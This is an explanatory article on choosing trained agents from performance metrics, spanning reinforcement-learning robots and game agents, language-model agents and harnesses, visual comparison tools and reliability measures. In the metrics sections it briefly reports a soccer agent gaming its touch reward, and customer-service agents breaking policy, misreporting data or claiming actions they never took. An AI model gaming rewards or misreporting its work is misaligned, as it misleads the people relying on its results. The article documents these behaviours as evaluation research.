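# Choosing between trained agents from a list of performance metrics

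## Agents, policies and scores

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes a series of actions to do a task. Examples include a program that plays a racing game, a robot arm that sorts parts, and a language model that fixes a software bug using tools for reading and editing files. Developers usually end up with more than one agent. A project can produce dozens that differ in their settings, their training time, or only the random number that training started from. Whoever picks one to use usually works from a model list, a table or panel that gives a few summary numbers for each agent, such as how often it succeeded, how much reward it collected, and how much it cost to run. Whether those numbers are enough to choose by depends on how they were produced.

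### A delivery robot

Suppose a small wheeled robot carries parcels from a loading bay to the offices of a large building. Engineers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. The program is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, treat whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, so even the robot's own motors belong to it.

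The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each situation. In a modern robot, it is usually a neural network that takes camera images and the battery level as input and outputs either a steering command or a set of probabilities from which the software draws a command. Training changes the policy, and the user gets the version that exists when training stops.

The designers decide what earns reward. In the textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a robot that collects empty cans earns 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. According to the same chapter, designers should reward what they want done, not their own ideas of how to do it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces but lose the game. In the delivery robot example, the robot earns 10 points for each delivery, and loses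 1 for each minute on the way and 5 for each collision.

An episode is one complete attempt. Here it starts when the robot leaves the loading bay and ends at the delivery or after ten minutes, whichever comes first. The recorded sequence of situations and actions along the way is the trajectory, and the total reward over the episode is the return. Five episodes might go like this:

| Episode | Delivered? | Minutes | Collisions | Return |
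|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 4 | 0 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| 2 | yes | 3 | 0 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| 3 | yes | 5 | 1 | 10 − 5 − 5 = 0 |
| 4 | no | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 5 | yes | 3 | 0 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

The average return is (6 + 7 + 0 − 10 + 7) / 5 = 2, and the success rate is four out of five, or 80%. Both are summary scores, which are single numbers that condense many episodes. They don't show what happened in episode 3 or episode 4. No episode had a return of 2, and a robot that took eight minutes for every delivery without ever failing or hitting anything would also average 2.

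*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy's performance as its expected return, the average over all the episodes it could ever produce. No test can measure this average exactly, so the paper estimates it by the mean of a sample of episodes; a sample of five gives a very loose estimate. Many researchers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a maze where the only reward is 1 at the goal. With a factor of 0.99, a route of 17 steps has a return of about 0.84. The paper says that when discounting is used only to help training, the reported score should be the undiscounted sum of rewards. Two lists that treat discounting differently can show different returns for identical behaviour.

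### Situations the agent brings about

To test an image classifier, an evaluator collects thousands of labelled photographs, shows every classifier the same ones and counts the right answers. A wrong answer on one photograph does not affect the next.

The delivery robot's evaluator has much less control over the test. Two robots can leave the same loading bay with the same parcel, but if one turns left at the first junction and the other turns right, one will be tested in the crowded canteen and the other in the freight lift. *VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a visual tool for inspecting agents, explains that the tester of a classifier chooses every sample, while the tester of an agent chooses only the start, and the policy and the environment determine the rest. Much of ordinary statistics assumes that test cases are independent of one another and of the answers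 given, which is not true here. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) makes this point about programs that learn to copy an expert, since each prediction the learner acts on changes what it will see next.

If a robot always avoids the canteen, its score contains no information about how it behaves in a crowd, and readers can't tell this from the score alone. This doesn't make the robots' scores unfair, since avoiding the canteen may be good driving.

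Driving programs can be tested both ways, so researchers have been able to measure how much the difference matters. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer from camera images in a simulated town. They first tested the models like classifiers, measuring how far each one's steering was from an expert driver's on recorded drives. Then they let the models drive. In a town none of the models had trained in, the correlation between average squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 in size among the better half of the models, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Two of the models had similar errors on the recordings, but one crashed in every trial, typically by turning at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips.

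When a model is tested on a recording, a bad turn doesn't affect the next image, which comes from the expert's drive. On the road, the same mistake puts the car somewhere the expert never was. Codevilla and colleagues found support for this explanation when they added recordings from cameras pointed 30 degrees to either side, which give some idea of the view from a car that has gone off course. With these recordings, the correlation rose to 0.77.

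Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) revisited the question in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, using 82 model variants, longer routes and a driving score that also penalises infractions. The correlations for two error measures fell from about 0.65 in the earlier work to 0.22 and 0.56. Because the models, routes and target score all changed together, it is unclear which caused the drop, but the result does not support using recordings as a substitute for driving.

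Tests of language-model agents have changed in a similar way. *OS Agents* (2025), a survey of agents that operate computers and phones, describes early test environments built from saved copies of websites, and later ones in which the agent acts, gets feedback and adjusts. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of interactive tasks, some difficulties depend on what the agent does. For example, a correction to the instructions may arrive when the agent first reads a certain document. An agent that never opens the document doesn't have to handle the correction, so two agents given the same task can face different difficulties.

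### Three uses of the same table

A table of average returns can help a researcher decide which training method is better, an engineer decide which saved version of one agent to keep, or a user decide which finished agent to use. What counts as good evidence depends on the decision, even though the table's columns look the same.

Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to one laboratory rat in a maze, and a training method with its settings fixed to a subspecies of rat. Just as one rat is too few to judge a subspecies, one agent is too few to judge a method. A researcher who compares methods therefore has to train many agents with each, changing only the training seed, the random number from which a training run starts. Even then, the result may not hold under other conditions. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) collects evidence that rankings of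 methods change with the settings, the environment and the number of episodes the researcher allows.

A policy can get better, get worse and recover within one training run, so developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, and must then choose between them. Echevarrieta and colleagues compared three common ways to choose: keep the last policy, keep the one that did best on recent training episodes, or pause training occasionally to run separate test episodes and keep the one that did best on those. They trained agents with a widely used algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 seeds for each task, and judged every policy from 500 fixed starting points. Separate test episodes led to the better policy in about 66% of the comparisons with either of the other methods. Where the latest policy had slipped back close to the run's average or below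 it, they beat keeping the last policy in every comparison that did not end in a tie. The test episodes required extra interaction equal to about a fifth of the training itself. On the easiest task, landing a simulated spacecraft, the last policy was already a good choice. All three methods generally recovered most of the available return, though keeping the last checkpoint usually lost some of it.

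Return may also be too coarse for choosing between agents. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes training agents for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and saving the policy every five rounds of training. The researchers did not automatically choose the last checkpoint, because they held that checkpoints differ subtly but meaningfully in how they drive even after training has settled. When they wanted an aggressive or timid driver, they considered overtaking attempts as well as lap time and finishing place.

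A user who needs a finished agent should choose differently from a researcher comparing training methods. Suppose one method produces five delivery robots with true average returns of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9, and another produces five robots that all average 4. The researcher should prefer the second method, because its mean is 4 and the first method's is 3. A building manager who needs one robot should take the one that averages 9, provided it performs as well when it runs again, even though the researcher would see it as an accident that distorts the comparison. The manager doesn't need to know whether the method would produce another robot like it. Similarly, a published finding that one method beats another is weak evidence about any particular robot.

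### Dashboards and leaderboards

Most model lists began as displays for monitoring training. While a training run is under way, an experiment tracker logs its settings and measurements. A run dashboard displays them, usually as a table with a row for each run and a chart of reward curves, which plot average return over the course of training. Intel Labs' *Coach Dashboard*, a typical example, lets a developer overlay several curves and switch the horizontal axis between training steps, episodes and elapsed time. The choice of axis can matter a good deal if one method learns from fewer episodes but needs longer for each. The dashboard can also load several runs of one method as a group and average them.

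Averaging over runs is suitable for comparing methods but not for picking an agent, because the averaged curve doesn't describe any single agent. A single run's curve has a milder form of this problem, because its latest point usually pools recent training episodes that several successive policies may have produced. Echevarrieta and colleagues also warn that estimates from training data tend to be optimistic. Anyone choosing from a dashboard therefore needs to test the saved policy separately, and preferably watch what it does. CleanRL's *Open RL Benchmark*, a public collection of more than 1,000 tracked runs, includes videos of the agents playing as well as the curves, settings, logs and exact command that reproduces each result.

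A leaderboard is a published model list sorted by a score. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* covers general-purpose language-model agents on six sets of tasks, among them coding, customer service and research. One published version had these rows at the top:

| Agent system | Language model | Average success | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 |
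| Smolagents | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 |
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 |
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 |

The agent in the fourth row costs about a thirteenth as much as the one in the first, and its success rate is 11 points lower, so a sensible buyer could want either. Four of the table's five rows contain the same language model.

### The model and its harness

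A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs software that gives it instructions and tools, carries out its actions, and returns the results. This software is called the harness, or scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, says the harness controls what the model sees, how its actions take effect, and when the episode ends. On that definition, an agent is the model and harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the same account, and its other terms closely match those used for the delivery robot. One attempt at a task is an episode, or run, and the transcript of messages and tool calls is the trajectory. Success depends on the state the agent leaves behind. If the agent reports that it booked a flight, the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

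Researchers disagree about how much the harness contributes to an agent's score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice among leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing software, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, while six leading models in the standard harness were only 4.9 points apart. On *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, by contrast, the model still accounts for most of the differences. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, object that most harness comparisons rest on single runs. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses, repeated runs with nothing changed, and found that on a set of hard tasks, switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as repeating a run did. No harness led across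 all the models. Some differences between harnesses were real, but they went in opposite directions depending on the model. The harness OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led a rival by 14 with another.

The kind of task probably explains part of the disagreement. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how similarly different harnesses rank the same models, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. The estimate is 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the second has a very wide margin of error.

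Much of this dispute is about how to assign credit for a score, which matters little to someone choosing a finished agent. Zhang and colleagues observe that people read the same score as a fact about the model, as a sign of the field's progress, or as a fact about the agent they might deploy, and that only the last reading is well defined. It is also the only reading the user needs, as long as they deploy the same combination of model and software that was tested. If a company sees the 73% in the top row of the leaderboard and then runs Claude Opus 4.5 inside its own software, it is using an agent that the leaderboard does not include.

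## How a model list works and what experts did with one

The first version of VISITOR, a tool that Metz and colleagues built for inspecting reinforcement learning agents, had no model list. Six experts tried it and had difficulty comparing several agents. The developers then added a list, among other changes, and showed the result to four experts. Most model lists come with no account of how anyone used them, but this one has a short account based on very few people.

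### The cards

The list fills a panel on the right of the screen. Each agent has a card with a small bar chart of summary scores, such as average reward, episode length and reward frequency (how often the agent obtains a reward). Metz and colleagues chose bars because the experts were used to them. The tool normalises the bars across all the agents in the list, so a bar's length shows only how the agent compares with the others. Hovering over a bar shows the true value.

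The choice of normalisation method can change how the bars compare a good deal. Suppose a list holds two delivery robots with average returns of 4.0 and 3.8. If the largest value fills its bar and the others are drawn in proportion, the second robot's bar is 95% as long as the first's, and the two look about equal. If the scale instead runs from the smallest value to the largest, the first robot's bar is full and the second's is empty. Under the proportional method, adding a third robot with a return of 8 would halve the first robot's bar, even though its driving hasn't changed. Proportional bars also stop making sense when some averages are negative, which can happen with these robots. Anyone who sees a large gap between two bars should therefore hover over both before trusting it. When normalised scores are added together, the choice of scale can also reverse the combined ranking.

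A longer bar doesn't always mean a better agent. In Seaquest, an Atari game where the player shoots enemies underwater while running out of oxygen, a long episode usually means that the agent has learned to surface for air, but for a delivery robot it means a late parcel. Reward frequency can distinguish an agent that collects many small rewards from one that collects a few large ones, but which is better depends on the task.

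Expanding a card shows any descriptions and tags the developers have attached, and a small chart of the accumulated reward for each sampled episode. The delivery robot that averaged 2 over five episodes would have five charts. In the chart for the failed delivery, the line would fall steadily to −10. In the one for the delivery with a collision, it would fall by a point a minute, drop suddenly by 5, and then rise by 10 on arrival to finish at 0. The cautious robot that takes eight minutes every time also averages 2, but its five charts would all look the same. The expanded card therefore shows much of what the average leaves out, though the charts only show when the robot gained or lost reward, not what it was doing.

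### From the list to a single decision

Before designing the tool, Metz and colleagues asked experts how they normally evaluated agents. The experts looked at metrics, such as accumulated reward and training loss, and watched the agent, mostly on video. Existing software such as TensorBoard, a program for plotting training data, already covered the metrics. Metz and colleagues thought the study of behaviour was underdeveloped, since it often involved only watching videos. None of the experts regularly used attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most influenced a decision, and they expected little from inspecting individual values inside the network.

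An analysis can involve dozens of episodes, each with thousands of steps, so it isn't practical for an analyst to watch everything. VISITOR therefore follows a standard sequence in visual analysis, starting with an overview, then filtering and zooming, then showing details on demand. The model list is part of the overview. An analyst scans the cards, notices an agent whose bars or episode charts look unusual, and selects some of its episodes.

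Those episodes then appear on a two-dimensional map. Each point is a situation the agent was in, and the software tries to place similar situations close together. All the agents share one map, so if two agents spend their time in different parts of the game, their points fall in different regions. A line joins the situations of each episode in order. The analyst can colour the points by reward or by chosen action, and hide the ones that don't matter. The analyst then picks a single step and sees the game image, the probability the policy gave to each action, and an attribution map for the action it chose.

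The second version of VISITOR has a decision point view, which helps users choose which step to look at by marking places where the agents' paths separate. Two game images are rarely identical, so the software first merges situations that lie within a set distance of each other. It then bundles all the trajectories between the same merged points into one line, which is thicker the more trajectories it contains. It colours points where the number of connections changes, on the assumption that a policy is branching off from the others there or rejoining them.

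This is a sensible way to shorten the search, but a coloured point doesn't prove that two agents would act differently in the same situation. Even a single agent can follow different paths from one episode to the next if it draws its actions from a set of probabilities or if the game has random events. If the set distance is too large, the software merges situations that differ in some important detail, and if it is too small, the agents seem to diverge at almost every point. The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm avoids some of these problems by checking which action each agent would choose in the same situation.

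### What the experts did

Five of the six experts in the first study had trained and evaluated agents for years, and the sixth had a more theoretical background. They explored the tool without a demonstration and then spent about 20 minutes on each of three Atari games. Two of the six returned for the second study and two new people joined, for a total of eight participants across both studies.

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the experts had to describe a single mediocre agent and suggest an improvement. Six of the eight noticed that it kept narrowly missing balls it should have caught. Six also found that the agent missed fewer balls if it always took the most probable action instead of drawing actions at random from the policy's probabilities. This change leaves the trained network as it was, so the same network can have two different sets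 of bars, depending on a setting that a card might not mention.

In Seaquest, the experts followed one policy through five checkpoints, from an untrained agent to the finished one. Technical problems reduced the group to five experts, all of whom identified the point in training when the agent learned to refill its oxygen. The model list let them compare the checkpoints' main metrics and see that reward stopped rising after an early improvement. Metz and colleagues attribute the plateau to the agent's failure to learn that it had to collect divers before refilling. Only two experts spotted that the divers mattered. To explain the plateau, the experts needed other views and some understanding of the game, as well as the metrics.

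MsPacman was the only task that resembled choosing an agent. The experts compared the performance and behaviour of two agents trained with slightly different configurations, and had to say which they preferred. Both agents could get stuck, but in different places, and most of the experts recognised that these places were consistent across runs. They could see this from a recurring pattern in the reward curves and from clusters of "stuck" situations on the map. The clusters stood out most when the experts coloured the points by action. One expert concluded that the first agent stayed in a corner because no reward was immediately available from there.

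Probably no one could have learned this from the bars, because getting stuck and playing slightly badly all the time both lower an agent's average reward. The difference matters to someone choosing an agent, because a small change to the reward might fix one that always stalls in the same corner.

The first group gave VISITOR about 6 out of 7 for usefulness in the Breakout and Seaquest tasks, but only 4.4 for comparing agents. They asked to see situations side by side and to have synchronised replays. After the changes, the two new experts gave it 6.0 for comparing agents.

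That rise can't be attributed to the model list, because the developers had also made the agents easier to tell apart in the reward charts and added the decision point view and a view of the networks' internal activity. Only two people gave the later rating, and neither had rated the earlier version, so the increase could just as well come from different people using the scale differently. The returning experts had seen both versions and thought the new one clearly better, which is somewhat stronger evidence, but they were judging all the changes together. One of the newcomers named the decision point view as their favourite addition.

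Experts may find a tool suitable for comparing agents without making better choices with it. Metz and colleagues report what the experts noticed about the two MsPacman agents, but not how often they preferred the better one. To test whether the list helps, researchers could give one group of experts the tool with the list and another group the tool without it. Both groups would choose between pairs of agents that the researchers had already tested over many further episodes, and the researchers would count the correct picks. If "better" meant only a higher average return, a plain sorted table might work equally well. A more demanding test would use agents with similar returns, one of which has a fault that the buyer would care about.

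### Pictures instead of bars

VISITOR handles a fairly small number of agents at once. For larger collections, Metz and colleagues point to a tool from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, described in *ReLVis* (2019). Saldanha, Praggastis and colleagues designed it for researchers with many training runs to track, and they applied it to as many as 141 runs on a single task.

The first screen of ReLVis groups the runs by their settings. Each run has a tiny line chart of reward over the course of training and five thumbnails, which the paper calls "squiggles". The software divides the run into five successive stretches and picks the episode with the median reward from each. For each of these episodes, it compresses the agent's observations into two dimensions and draws the path they trace. Episodes with similar behaviour should produce similar shapes. Clicking opens larger charts that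 arrange the squiggles by reward or by similarity, and a further selection opens a video and the raw record of states and actions.

Saldanha and colleagues put behaviour on the first screen because they don't consider reward a robust sign that an agent does what its developers want. In one of their examples, an agent had to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. They found three successful strategies: a single swing, a double swing, and holding the pendulum up when it started there. In another, a car had to climb a steep hill by first backing up a neighbouring one to gain momentum. Some agents received a reward only at the goal, and others received one for their height. These rewards are not comparable, so sorting the list by average reward would have been meaningless. Plots of the cars' actions still showed that agents rewarded only at the goal had learned to use the neighbouring hill.

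The thumbnails also have weaknesses. Each one comes from an episode with median reward, so a robot that fails one delivery in five would almost never have a failure among its thumbnails. People also need to learn to read them. In the first VISITOR study, the experts made little use of the map of situations, which is built on the same idea, and sometimes found it overwhelming. It is unclear whether the squiggles in the thumbnails are any easier to read, because the developers evaluated ReLVis only by working through examples themselves.

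### Newer comparison tools

Few tools explain trained policies visually. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only ten works that take this approach, fewer than for any other it identified. Some tools don't compare agents. *RLInspect* (Kalra, Singh and Jose, 2024), for example, describes one that examines a single training run, partly because reward can seem to rise while performance is falling.

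*AutoDOViz*, from IBM (Weidele, Afzal and colleagues, 2023), does compare agents. It automates the search for a good agent and gives the user a list of the best ones found. For each agent, it provides a graph of how often the agent moves between situations and a short set of logical rules that approximate its policy. Thirteen data scientists tried the tool, and twelve read the graphs entirely correctly. Eleven strongly agreed that knowing how the separate parts of the reward behaved made them more comfortable about using an agent in production. Comfort is a questionable measure, though, because a clear display can make a poor agent look trustworthy. Also, none of the study's tasks was to choose an agent. Some participants thought the list of agents itself needed more work.

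More of the recent work is on language-model agents. Two tools from 2025 deal with agents that write code. *SeaView* (Bula, Pujar and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of agents that repair software, and *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares language models inside an agent that builds prediction programs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) covers nine benchmarks, from coding to customer service. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) works with the logs of any agent that calls tools.

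| Tool | First screen | Behind a click | Evaluation with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bula and colleagues | Harness, language model, percentage of issues resolved | Tasks gained and lost between two versions, set-up failures, trajectories | Survey of 10 researchers and developers |
| Wang and colleagues | Share of programs that failed, running time and prediction error | Tree of attempts, code, differences between versions, packages used | Five experts exploring cases |
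| Kapoor and colleagues | Accuracy and cost | Full logs of the runs | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Calls to each tool in each run, with score, cost, time or tokens | Graph of one run, joint graph of several | None |

Other lists could copy SeaView's simple comparison screen. If two agents each solve 40 tasks out of 100, the screen separates the tasks that only the first solved from those that only the second solved, and the user can open both trajectories for any of them. Another screen picks out tasks that failed for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a lost connection. Nine of the ten people surveyed considered the comparison useful, and those who had done it by hand usually needed 10 to 30 minutes each time. However, the survey covered the work of comparing versions and did not test what people concluded with and without the tool.

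Wang and colleagues provide the clearest case of a first screen that could lead to the wrong choice. They ran five unnamed language models 20 times each on predicting house prices. On the overview of all 100 runs, the third model looked the worst because most of its programs crashed and the ones that worked predicted poorly. One click further in, a chart of the software packages each model used showed that this model kept using LightGBM, which wasn't installed on the test machine, while the other models had switched to something else. One of the experts suggested that the model might be less flexible rather than inferior, and that much of its code might work if the package were available. A company that has LightGBM installed could therefore reject a good model because of its bar on the chart, though it would be right to hold the result against the model if it expects other software to be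 missing from its machines.

The logs mattered even more on the leaderboard of Kapoor and colleagues, which plots accuracy against cost. After running one customer-service agent, the researchers discovered from its logs that its instructions contained examples from the benchmark, and they removed the agent from the analysis. Its accuracy and cost would not have revealed the problem so directly. A "click for details" link is of limited use when there are thousands of logs. The evaluation comprised 21,730 runs, too many for anyone to read, so the researchers used a language model to search the logs for particular kinds of behaviour.

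Wu and colleagues address this with a joint graph that resembles VISITOR's decision point view. The software merges similar steps from several runs and shows the steps that only some runs took as branches. In a demonstration with gene data, the highest-scoring run followed a direct route, while the next two made extra tool calls off that route. Three runs are too few to establish that the extra calls caused the lower scores. The software also has to infer some of the links between steps, and the developers have not yet fully tested how accurately it does this. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) offers comparable graphs for software agents and divides each run into phases, so that users can compare failed runs with successful ones.

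Two studies from 2026 measured how well people performed with such tools, rather than their opinions of them. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested a display for long-running agents with eight participants. Each used the new display for one run and an existing dashboard for another, and answered questions about what the agent had done, how it had spent its time and what it had produced. The researchers recorded speed and accuracy. This tests whether people understand a run, which is necessary for choosing well between agents, but it doesn't test the choice itself.

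*Insights Generator* (2026) went further and measured whether experts' changes improved an agent. Professional engineers each received an automatically written report on an agent's past runs and had up to two hours to improve the agent's harness. The researchers randomly assigned reports from two rival systems, concealed which system had written each one, and scored the modified agents on held-out tasks. On one benchmark, with eight engineers in each group, the agents averaged 20.49% with one system's reports and 18.40% with the other's, a difference of about three tasks out of 144 that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The unmodified agent had scored 19.44%, so the engineers in the lower-scoring group made it slightly worse on average. The system with the higher average had a clearer advantage on a second benchmark. These engineers were modifying an agent,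 not choosing one, but researchers could test a model list in the same way, by scoring the agents that people choose with it on tasks that those people had not seen and that were not used to make the list.

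## Choosing what each agent is measured on

A card has room for only a few numbers, and developers tend to fill it with whatever the training software already records. A better way to choose a metric is to take two agents that a user would treat differently and check whether the metric gives them different values.

### Return, length, reward frequency and success

Average return reflects every judgement, good or bad, that the designers built into the reward. Under the delivery robot's reward, a robot that always arrives in two minutes but hits something on every trip averages 10 − 2 − 5 = 3, which beats the cautious eight-minute robot's 2. Most building managers would prefer the cautious one. If the reward subtracted 10 points per collision instead of 5, the fast robot would average −2 and the order would reverse, even though neither robot's driving had changed.

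Reward frequency has the same problem, and it also ignores how large the rewards are. *Interactive Visualization for Testing Markov Decision Processes* (McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues, 2017) describes a soccer agent that earned reward for touching the ball. The agent stood beside the ball and "vibrated" to touch it as often as possible, instead of moving it up the field. Such an agent has a high reward frequency, and probably a high return, but it can't play soccer.

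A long episode is usually a good sign in Seaquest but a bad one for the delivery robot. For language-model agents, length usually means the number of steps or tool calls, and a low count can mean that the agent skipped required actions. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) compared three models on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where the agent changes orders and bookings. Kimi-K2-Thinking made the fewest tool calls, about seven per task, but it also left out the most required actions, about 0.7 per task, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the other two models. Averaging length over successful episodes only would stop quick failures from looking efficient, though an agent that solves only the easy tasks would still look fast.

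Success rate is usually the metric closest to what a user wants, but it depends on what the test counts as a success. τ-bench mostly checks the end result, such as whether the database holds the right booking. Cao and colleagues had a language model read each run and check six further requirements, including whether the agent followed company policy, reported data accurately and had actually done what it told the customer it had done. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded 68% of the time and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61%. Counting only successes with no violations, the rates fell to 16% for Mistral-Large-3 and 27% for Kimi-K2-Thinking. Across the three models and two sets of tasks, between 27% and 78% of successes contained at least one violation.

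The researchers checked all 131 flagged successes on the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% of them. This check doesn't cover violations the judge missed. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three agents compared and came out best, so its lead is less convincing than the reversal between the other two.

Some violations also matter much more than others. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on a successor to τ-bench broke at least one procedural rule. One common breach was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which doesn't necessarily affect the result. A company could reasonably ignore this but reject an agent that invents a confirmation number.

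If a test awards partial marks, someone also has to choose the score that counts as a pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.75. Raising it to 0.90 changes the order of agents ranked by how many tasks they pass on every attempt. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.74, where 1 means the same order.

### Two agents that both score 60%

Suppose two agents each attempt the same ten tasks five times. Agent X always solves six of the tasks and never solves the other four. Agent Y solves each task in three of its five runs. Both succeed in 30 of 50 runs.

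After a short trial, a company could give X the six kinds of task it can do and send the rest to a person. Y is not reliable on any kind of task, and a customer who asks it the same question twice may get two different answers. However, Y is the better choice if failures are easy to spot and harmless, because its chance of at least one success in five attempts at a task is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, while X will never solve the four kinds of task it fails.

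Outcome consistency measures this difference. For each task, p is the share of runs that succeeded, and the task's score is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The metric is the mean score over all tasks. X scores 1 on every task, because p is either 1 or 0. Y scores (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04 on every task, because p is always 0.6.

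| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks solved in at least one run | 60% | 100% |
| Tasks solved in every run | 60% | 0% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

The two middle rows are known as pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. These figures are easier to explain than a squared formula, and they can differ widely for real agents. In the retail test by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 had a success rate of 79%, but solved 92% of the tasks at least once in four runs and only 58% all four times.

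Outcome consistency can't replace the success rate, because an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1. It also partly depends on the success rate. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can't score below 0.64, however its failures are spread across tasks, while one that succeeds half the time can score 0.

### Twelve measures of reliability

The formula comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), in which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess their systems. They found four recurring concerns: whether a system behaves the same way each time (consistency), copes with altered conditions (robustness), can predict when it is likely to fail (predictability), and limits the harm from its failures (safety). They divided these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores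 better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| | Kinds of action | 1 − average difference between two runs' mixes of actions |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average number of edits that turn one run's sequence into another's, divided by the longer sequence's length |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and so on |
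| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
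| | Brier score | 1 − mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 − average severity among tasks with a violation |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. If an agent solves 60% of its tasks and reports 60% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Its Brier score, subtracted from 1 so that higher is better, is 1 − (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.76. Another agent with the same success rate might report 95% confidence on the tasks it solved and 30% on the ones it failed. It would score about 0.96 on the same scale, and a user could send only the low-confidence cases to a person.

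To get one score for each dimension, Rabanser and colleagues average the three robustness metrics and use the Brier score alone for predictability. For consistency, they first average the two metrics on actions, then average the result with outcome and resource consistency. Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and doesn't include safety.

### The test

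They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, which has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The second was the airline part of τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26. Removing the faulty tasks improved the agents' measured calibration in particular, since an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

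Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the team turned off random sampling, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. For prompt robustness, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typos. For environment robustness, the software renamed data fields and changed the format of dates and times. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for violations.

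Two details of the tests may have raised the robustness scores. The test software triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retried the call itself up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. On those figures, the agent would have to handle a fault in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Some rewordings also made the task easier. In one sample question, the agent has to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of the "equivalent" versions names Paris.

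### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months while overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but varied more in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most agents handled the faults and format changes well, but some lost considerable accuracy when the instructions were reworded. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA, so newer agents there estimated how often they fail more accurately but were no better at identifying which answers were wrong. Violations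 became less frequent, and wrong charges or refunds remained the most common kind.

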